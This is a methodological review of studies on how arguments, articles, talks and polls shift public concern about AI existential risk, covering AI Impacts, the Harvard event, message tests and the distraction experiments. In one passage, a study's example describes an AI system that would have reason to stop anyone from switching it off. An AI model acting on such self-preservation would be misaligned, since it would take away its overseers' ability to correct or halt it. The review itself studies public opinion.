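Suppose the average estimate of AI risk rises from 20 to 26 per cent among people who read about AI, and from 20 to 24 per cent among people who read about gardening. The text about AI then accounts for only 2 of the 6 points. Some of those 2 points could still be politeness, because readers of the AI text may guess which answer the researcher wants, while the gardening text gives no hint. Researchers also need to assign people to the groups at random, since people who choose to attend a talk on human extinction probably differ from those who don't.

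Comparison groups also helped in the New York University experiment on anthropomorphic language, because Hou and colleagues had asked different questions about loss of control before and after participants read the text.

### Eleven texts, one of them about music

AI Impacts also tested its list of ten arguments on the public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts recruited participants in the United States through Positly, an online survey service. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again. Ten of the texts were the arguments on the list. The eleventh was a control. AI Impacts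 introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a good deal to music production.

In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent didn't change them. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, the evidence for an overall shift is weak, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time if everyone who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way.

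AI Impacts got a very different result when it listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose answers it reports, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. But AI Impacts compared successive polls, not randomly assigned groups within one poll, so the polls may have differed in other ways.

A few counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect, which one reader of the post found embarrassing "as a human", but this is less embarrassing if the counterarguments were good. One of the ten arguments, which Grace and Young call "human non-alignment", is that people who broadly agree about what is good today might choose outcomes that others would consider catastrophic if AI gave them much more power. One objection they list is that this applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't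 show that AI is unusually dangerous. Someone who started at 24 per cent, the average first answer, could reasonably give a lower number after reading that. However, the participants read the objections last and saw no replies to them. Their answers might have gone back up if they had then read a defender's reply.

The music text ranked third among the eleven for being compelling, but third from the bottom for raising people's estimates. AI Impacts described this as "a bit of a blow" to the idea that people can recognise a real argument when they see one. Under a forum copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, one reader suggested that the text makes a good case that AI will contribute to music production. People may have rated it for that claim and ignored the introduction about threats to humanity. That seems likely, and it makes the ratings poor evidence about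 apparent force, since a text can seem convincing without making anybody more worried. The ratings also hardly differed, with every text, including the one about music, averaging between 2 and 3 out of 5.

Some answers were hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but then lowered their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

### Which argument did best

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control: people with great power choosing badly, people using AI to make catastrophic tools, and change happening too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, including the comparison with a second species and the argument from competent non-aligned agents, which is the closest to Carlsmith's. Arguments about opaque systems, the size of AI's effects and the interaction of many agents did worse, and the argument from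 expert opinion came last.

Each place in this order rests on very few readers, which limits its use for choosing a retelling. If AI Impacts divided 500 people evenly among eleven texts, about 45 read each one. At the average rates, 9 of them would raise their answer, 7 would lower it and 29 would leave it unchanged. In a group of that size, the gap between the shares going up and down has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, while the average gap was only 5 points. The participant who went from 26 per cent to zero would alone have lowered the group's average by almost 0.6 points, nearly half the typical rise. The broad pattern, in which three arguments about human conduct came ahead of three about new agents, is slightly better supported than any single place because it combines about 135 people on each side, but it would still need to be tested again before anyone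 relied on it.

AI Impacts was surprised that the argument from expert opinion failed, because campaigners use it constantly. But participants were told that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, and their own average estimate had started at 24 per cent. Several readers noticed that the lower expert figure gave the average participant a reason to worry less. The text may have lowered people's estimates because they believed it. One reader suggested naming individual experts with more extreme views, such as Geoffrey Hinton, with the sceptic Yann LeCun as a contrast. That might reverse the result, but picking the most worried experts would mislead listeners about what experts in general believe.

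### Sliders, text boxes and buttons

AI Impacts had some people type their estimates, some set them with a slider, and others click a button for a range such as 5 to 25 per cent. The method affected both the estimates and how often people changed them.

People using the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. AI Impacts attributes this to the difficulty of hitting the same number twice with a slider if you don't remember what it was. Someone who drags it to 31 and later to 34 will appear to have become more worried. The buttons should have led to fewer recorded changes, since moving from 6 to 20 per cent leaves a person within the same range. Yet people using buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number, which AI Impacts found surprising.

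The buttons also produced substantially lower estimates before anyone had read an argument. Two of them were for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent", and AI Impacts suspects that seeing those options made low answers feel more acceptable. To average the button answers with the others, AI Impacts replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean, so "5 to 25 per cent" became about 11 per cent (√(5 × 25)). This is sensible, but another convention, such as using the midpoint of each range (15 per cent in this case), would give a different average.

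Much larger effects of this kind are possible. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5 per cent. When the researchers showed people from the same sample some examples of low-probability events and asked for the odds instead, the median was about 1 in 15 million. No argument in these studies moved people nearly as much. Most people probably have no estimate of the chance of human extinction until a researcher asks, and then make one up using whatever cues are in the question.

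People also find probabilities confusing in simpler cases. A reader who knew the psychology of argumentation mentioned experiments in which researchers describe a group that is 70 per cent engineers and 30 per cent lawyers, then pick a member at random. Some people say there is a fifty-fifty chance that the person is an engineer. This reader thought AI Impacts might get different results by asking where people stood on a scale from 0 to 10. Another reader didn't know what "substantially disempowered" meant, and would have struggled to give any number. Both problems make it risky to read a reported 24 per cent as what somebody really expects, but researchers can still compare two groups that answered the same question in the same format.

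### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions before and after a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The presentation was longer and more balanced than those in most of the other studies.

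About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to 60–80 per cent, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent.

That figure makes the change look larger than it was. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers in order, and because the ranges are so wide, a few people moving from one range to the next may be enough to shift it by 20 points. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

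| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

One other attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the differences between them appeared only after the event.

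Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little changed their estimates, and all nine raised them. Random variation can't easily explain this, because if each had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, the chance of all nine raising it would have been 1 in 512 (0.5⁹). But a wish to agree with the speaker would also raise estimates, and the event had no control group to measure that effect. Kestin and Soares mention this kind of social pressure and point out that the polling was anonymous, which probably reduced it.

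The evidence from the experts is weaker. Only two of the ten changed their answers, and both moving in the same direction could easily happen by chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections. The experts may also have heard all the arguments before.

The talk may have conveyed information that was new mainly to newcomers, which would explain the pattern among the other groups. The pattern would also fit if people without firm opinions tend to adopt those of whoever spoke last. A similar talk by a sceptic would help to separate these explanations. If newcomers lowered their estimates by 12 points after hearing the sceptic, that would suggest the Harvard result was due more to how easily newcomers are swayed than to the strength of the argument. In contrast, superforecasters and experts in a forecasting tournament failed to converge on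 the risk from AI after months of debate, even though the organisers gave them incentives to persuade one another.

The audience was far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5 per cent. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the 89 already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll and about 40 per cent in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed. The audience had chosen to attend an evening lecture with "everyone dies" in the title, and the 89 had also chosen to stay and complete a second survey. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk didn't impress them, the results from the 89 overstate its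 effect.

Soares was also measuring the success of his own talk. He and Kestin published their questions, numbers and limitations, and readers can check most of their calculations, so there is no particular reason to suspect the data, but the interpretation deserves more caution. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little about the topic before. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people were updating their beliefs. But a fluent speaker can also make people more confident in a mistaken belief. A newcomer who learned during the hour how widely informed people disagree might have had good reason to become less confident.

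### News items and short texts

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran the earliest of these tests. In December 2022 it began showing people articles and videos from the ordinary media, including clips of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles.

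The Observatory had no control group, and one of its two measures counted only increases. It treated a higher percentage as a sign of increased awareness, and grouped people whose estimates fell with those whose estimates stayed the same, as "no effect". By that rule, AI Impacts' main poll would show that the arguments worked on 20 per cent of people, and the 15 per cent who became less worried would be counted as unaffected. The average rise of 6.8 points avoids this problem because it takes falls into account.

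For its other measure, the Observatory asked people to list three events that might cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Only about 7 per cent mentioned AI before seeing the article or video. Afterwards, on average 40 per cent moved AI up their list or added it. This is unsurprising, since they had just read or watched something about AI causing human extinction.

A second round in April 2023 tested seven more items on 50 Americans each.

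| Item | Average rise in the estimated chance of extinction (points) | Average rise in concern, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time, article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

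The Existential Risk Observatory concluded that trusted outlets have more influence. More than 80 per cent of the people who saw items from the Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time expressed some trust in them, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox News. The concern scores fit this conclusion fairly well, but the probability estimates don't. The two Time articles differed by 7 points, and the Fox News video raised estimates about as much as the Economist did, though groups of 50 can easily differ this much by chance. Yudkowsky's article, which called for shutting down AI development altogether, may have raised estimates the most because of its content, but it raised concern no more than the other Time article did, so which item was most persuasive depends on the measure used.

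By April 2023 the share of people who mentioned AI before seeing any item had risen from about 7 to 12 per cent. ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime, and the Observatory thinks the press coverage may explain the increase. Opinion was changing outside the experiments, which is a further reason to compare people with others surveyed at the same time.

Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a smaller outreach trial. He gave each of 100 people one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. One reported experts' views. Another explained how a machine might take its goals too literally, with the genie and King Midas as examples. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell an honest candidate from a schemer. The fourth was a story about people gradually losing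 control as companies and governments handed decisions to AI.

Afterwards, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned. Wilson hadn't asked how concerned they were beforehand, so he relied on their own impressions of how they had changed. This is weaker evidence than asking about their concern before and after, because people who are asked how a warning affected them can tell which answer would be helpful. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family, who may have been especially keen to help.

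Readers of the story about gradual loss of control reported the largest changes, and readers of the text about literal goals the smallest, but the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant. Wilson also mistakenly cites an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228 as proof that the readings had a moderate effect on concern. He calculated it from the differences between the texts, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern equally. The trial does show that most people will say three minutes of reading has made them more worried, which is useful to know before paying for a larger study.

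### Fear, hope and a control group

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran a better-designed test of articles about existential risk, which she describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe if bad actors used them or if the systems got out of control. One article concentrated on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

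People who read the frightening article rated the existential risk highest, followed by readers of the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9 per cent gave the risk the maximum score of 7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The share of them who gave it the lowest score was a third as large as in the control group. Because the articles were assigned at random, these differences are good evidence that an article can change what people say about existential risk, at least for a few minutes.

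All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, but readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles also had stronger intentions than the control group to read more about the subject and talk about it, but these effects were small and nobody checked whether people did so.

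Each tone had only one article, so something other than tone could account for the differences, as the director of the Existential Risk Observatory suggested in a comment. For example, the hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk, which gave readers information as well as encouragement. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asked readers to interpret the results with caution. These doubts apply less to the comparisons with the control group than to her explanations based on particular emotions.

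Later experiments have mostly examined other questions. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three experiments with more than 10,000 people that mainly tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms.

### One victim or many

Human extinction from AI has no victims yet to describe, and a statistic about billions of people is hard to picture. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues tested whether a story about a single victim raises concern more than statistics do. They wrote short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about what happened to an individual and another that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain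 and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

Concern rose after every kind of story, and it rose more when the story had an individual victim. The overall rise could partly reflect participants guessing what the researchers were interested in. This is less likely to explain the difference between the versions, because both groups had read about AI and could make the same guess. That difference was small, at 0.06 points on the measure of concern (p = 0.016).

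The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. People found the stories about individuals more vivid, and this accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. The remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The stories had no comparable effect on concern through how controllable the risk seemed. A caption in the researchers' summary reverses the vividness result, apparently by accident. The mediation result is less secure than the main result because researchers can assign a story at random but can't assign how vivid it seems. A person who is already anxious might both imagine the story more vividly and worry more about it.

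Most of these harms were not existential, and most of the stories came from news reports. The story closest to a catastrophe was a hypothetical one about a nerve agent designed by AI, and the version with an individual victim was the most compelling story in the study. The danger in that story came from people misusing a tool, so a vivid account of it does not help readers understand the claim that a system might pursue unintended goals. To illustrate that claim as vividly, a writer would have to invent the events as well as the victim, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in their story about Sable.

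Stories can make a risk feel closer without changing what people want done about it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The As-If Machine*, using two subjects unrelated to the dangers of AI. They built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in which a policy failure has occurred. The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. In one example, the writer has to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second experiment, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupts the writer's day. Each experiment had two control groups. One read a professionally written story on the same subject, and the other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

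In both experiments, writing about their own lives made the risk feel closer to participants than reading the professional story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Support for satellite security policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger effects on the less polarising subject, but they also replaced two policy questions with seven more sensitive ones between the experiments, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

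People who knew less about the subject generally changed their views more, as at Harvard. The control groups here make it harder to attribute this to politeness. The pattern suggests that AI risk arguments will have their largest effects on people who haven't heard them before, and that these effects will shrink as more of the public hears the arguments.

### What a rise in concern leaves open

None of these studies tested whether people could follow the argument they had read. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood it, but people often think they understand things they can't explain. Hou and colleagues used a reading test with a pass mark of 7 out of 9, but passing it shows only that people had paid attention to the text, which is easier than working out whether its conclusion follows.

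The study of victims used Yudkowsky's thought experiment about asking an AI system to copy a strawberry down to its cells as an example of poor communication. The strawberry is hard to find frightening, and Ward and colleagues recommended something easier to imagine. One reader objected that the strawberry was there to illustrate a technical problem, not to increase concern. In this reader's view, concern is a reasonable stand-in for understanding if people have grasped something true about the world, but a bad target otherwise. That seems right, because a writer who aims only at concern would replace the strawberry with the nerve agent, and readers would end up more worried about a different problem. Ward and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They took no position on whether increasing concern is good, and acknowledged that vividness can go too far, as it may have done for nuclear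 power in the television series *Chernobyl*.

Understanding the argument better does not always make people more worried. AI Impacts' participants started with an average estimate of 24 per cent, well above Carlsmith's 5 per cent in 2021 and the superforecasters' 1 per cent. Someone who had been imagining a robot uprising might reasonably lower their estimate after working through Carlsmith's six premises. The Existential Risk Observatory would have recorded that communication had no effect on that person.

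Surveys of specialists don't settle whether learning about AI risk makes people more or less worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may have worried the others, but people who were already worried also had more reason to learn about it. At Harvard, by contrast, the people most familiar with the arguments ended the evening with lower estimates than the newcomers.

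These studies also don't show how long the effects last, because the researchers all asked their final questions soon after people had finished reading or listening. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. A month later, when the fright has worn off, people could still use the argument only if they remembered why a system might resist correction, not just that they had been frightened.

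Of these studies, AI Impacts' text about music comes closest to testing understanding, because a reader who follows the argument should be able to tell that one text supports the conclusion and another doesn't. A stronger version would replace the irrelevant text with a flawed argument about extinction, and test whether people who had first read a sound argument were better at spotting the flaw. The reader who was embarrassed by the effect of counterarguments also suggested following each objection with a reply. If estimates simply rose again, people might only be agreeing with whatever they had read last. But if estimates settled somewhere in between, and people could explain why, the exchange would have taught them something, whether or not it left them more afraid.

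## Extinction or nearer harms: polls, message tests and campaigns

Campaigners who want governments to limit AI need people to vote, protest or write to a representative because of it, not just give a higher estimate of the risk in a survey. They disagree about whether talk of extinction moves people to act. Some think speakers should state the risk of extinction plainly, while others would begin with lost jobs and harm to children. Both camps cite polls, which often seem to conflict because pollsters asked about different things.

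### Agreeing, expecting, ranking and acting

A pollster can ask whether people agree that a risk deserves attention, how likely they think it is, how high it ranks among the problems they care about (its salience), or what they would do about it. The same person can show strong concern on one of these questions and little on another without being inconsistent. Someone might agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority, but put the chance at 2 per cent, worry more about the rent, and never sign a petition, much as many homeowners pay for fire insurance but rarely think about fire.

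Agreeing with a statement demands the least of a respondent. Kestin and Soares compared their Harvard audience with two polls on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. In July 2023, 70 per cent of the American voters polled agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40 per cent of the Harvard undergraduates polled did. Students at one university aren't typical of voters, so the gap doesn't show that opinion fell between the two polls. Neither figure shows how likely people thought extinction was, since it can make sense to give priority to an unlikely disaster.

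People who reject the statement may still want governments to act. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war could put off people who care strongly about those threats or don't find the comparison credible, though its data don't clearly show this.

People can also agree with both sides. In a survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, majorities considered the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI a good reason to develop it, and the risks a good reason not to. An AI company or a protest group could therefore accurately quote only the finding that supports its position.

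### Where AI ranks

The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation is a non-profit that wants the public to pressure governments over AI. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

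Many more people expressed concern when the questions were about AI alone, with 60 per cent worried about its effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the survey, adds that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. People who considered one worry at a time were therefore about as likely to express concern about control as about jobs. Campaigners can correctly say both that most people fear losing control of AI and that hardly anybody treats AI as a leading problem.

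AI's rank also depends on how researchers divide up the list of problems. The Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) published a later Seismic survey in which Swedes named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make both worse. They were most pessimistic about its effects on disinformation and unemployment, and health care was one of the few areas where they expected it to help. A respondent who worries about AI because of fraud or war may tick crime or war instead of AI.

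AI ranked higher among people's concerns in a 2026 poll by the British research firm Public First, which questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. AI may have become more salient since Seismic's survey, but the two polls covered different countries, and asking about the next five years favours problems that people expect to grow.

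International averages also hide large differences between countries. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that 40 per cent of Generation Z in the United States and India called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with about 13 per cent in China. A message that many young Americans already agree with might therefore be new to young people in China.

In October 2025, a smaller American study, *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M., asked 403 people to rate 16 possible problems from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job loss came fourth, and handing more and more control to AI came seventh. Superintelligence came thirteenth, but its average score was still above 2, the point labelled "somewhat concerned". Relationships with AI companions came fifteenth, whereas Seismic's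 survey, which asked about harm to human relationships in general, found slightly more people worried about relationships than about jobs. A small change in how a worry is described may therefore move it a long way up or down a list.

About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. One example, in the entry on superintelligence, was a system told to make as much money as possible, which would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. suggests that many people had already formed stable views, or were too worried for a few paragraphs to make much difference. If either is true, campaigners may not be able to raise concern much just by explaining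 the risks more fully.

### Eighteen messages, four at a time

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make people act. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and the worst at making them want to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

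This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, has a real advantage over asking people to rate each message. Many people give everything a high rating, which makes the messages hard to tell apart, but here they have to choose. A simple way to calculate a message's score is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Research firms often fit a more elaborate statistical model to the same choices. In this test each message would have appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). The figures in the table are invented and assume 3,500 appearances per message to keep the arithmetic simple.

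| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,225 | 525 | +0.20 |
| B | 875 | 875 | 0 |
| C | 525 | 1,225 | −0.20 |

Jobs came first in the real test, and messages about children also did very well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often chosen as worst, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

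The test can't support such a strong conclusion. Every question produces one best choice and one worst choice, so the messages' scores add up to zero, and some must be negative even if every message works. Suppose four messages would persuade 40, 38, 36 and 34 people in every 100 to sign a petition. The last is only slightly weaker than the first, but people who judged the messages accurately would choose it as the worst every time. They would do the same if the figures were 4, 3, 2 and 1. To find out whether a message about extinction has any effect, researchers would need a control group and a count of how many people in each group signed a real petition.

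Some evidence suggests that such a message can have an effect. In a pilot study by Wilson, who later ran the trial with four texts, 52 per cent of people said one three-minute explanation of superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent said it had made them moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These results bear on a question the message test left out, but like those of the later trial, they are only people's own impressions.

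Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. Another writer's three messages about extinction might have done better, or worse. Keeping the messages equal in length may also have put extinction at a disadvantage, because a test of single sentences favours conclusions that people will accept without an argument. Everyone knows what it means to lose a job, but the claim that AI could cause extinction needs several premises before it sounds reasonable.

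Messages about weapons of mass destruction had middling results, which complicates the explanation that people respond to concrete harms and ignore catastrophes. A weapon built with AI's help could kill millions, and few respondents can have experienced one. These messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Familiarity may matter more than the size of the disaster or how close it is to people's own lives.

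Two of the paper's four authors work at Seismic, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They tested a strategy that people like them might use, and they recommend it, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Their stake in the strategy doesn't suggest that they set out to make extinction warnings look bad. They believe the risk is real and say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

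### Why extinction might be a poor slogan

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result: people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with anything they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers take these ideas from work on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has directly shown these mechanisms at work in messages about AI. In the Oxford student's experiment, the most frightening of three articles produced the highest support for a pause in AI development, which would be unexpected if people mostly shut out reminders of death.

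A personal story may make people pay attention, but much of their worry about AI already concerns other people. In Travis M.'s study, 55 per cent of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35 per cent were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Forty-three per cent were more worried about society than about themselves, and 2.4 per cent were more worried about themselves.

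The paper also uses Google searches as a rough measure of salience. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement appeared but stayed very low overall. By contrast, searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose sharply in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. However, searches indicate curiosity rather than support for a law, and one shocking news story can prompt many searches for a week.

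Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since fear of annihilation did mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that when the television film *The Day After* appeared in 1983, people already knew the images of Hiroshima and millions remembered the Second World War. This is a good reply, and it implies that extinction from AI could become a more effective theme after a frightening event. In a discussion that The Argument published with one of its polls of American voters, one speaker worried that it would take a crisis to make the dangers of AI more salient.

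### Whether one fear crowds out another

Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it makes people neglect the harm AI does now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly article on how the public discusses risks, cites the editorial as an example of critics' attempts to push discussion of extinction aside.

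*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this idea between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

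The headlines about extinction made people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
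|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Their impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
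| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The adjusted values account for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers registered 69 in advance, and if all of them had been false, about three or four (69 × 0.05) would still have passed the usual significance test by chance.

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction critics predicted. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would have less impact, but the result narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The larger third study did not replicate it. A small distraction effect remains possible, but the experiments give no good reason to believe in one. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and the impact of both as about the same.

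*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". Travis M.'s results lend this some support, because people who worried more about any one of his 16 problems tended to worry more about all the rest. But survey participants can rate every harm as serious, while a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. If an editor replaces an article on biased hiring software with one about superintelligence, readers may never hear about the software.

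Politicians have also raised this concern. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. To test whether they do, researchers would need to study institutions, for example by counting what committees discuss and what funders pay for before and after a wave of warnings. Even then, both subjects might have gained because attention to AI as a whole had grown. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

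### Saying it plainly

Nate Soares thinks campaigners and policy specialists are far too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he argues that listeners who sense a speaker's embarrassment treat the belief as embarrassing, and that they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as sensible. He describes a dinner at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

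Soares's main evidence is the prepublication response to his book with Yudkowsky. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, and famous people they emailed without an introduction seldom replied. Soares admits that this evidence is partly filtered. He also reports that none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately were yet willing to endorse it publicly, so blunt speech had apparently won their agreement without getting them to act.

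A dispute over a Californian bill, SB 1047, shows how hard it is to learn from a single campaign. In Soares's summary, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares concluded that it had been too mild to make sense, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about regulation as a threat to competition, as if extinction had never come up. He accepts that the outcome fits both theories.

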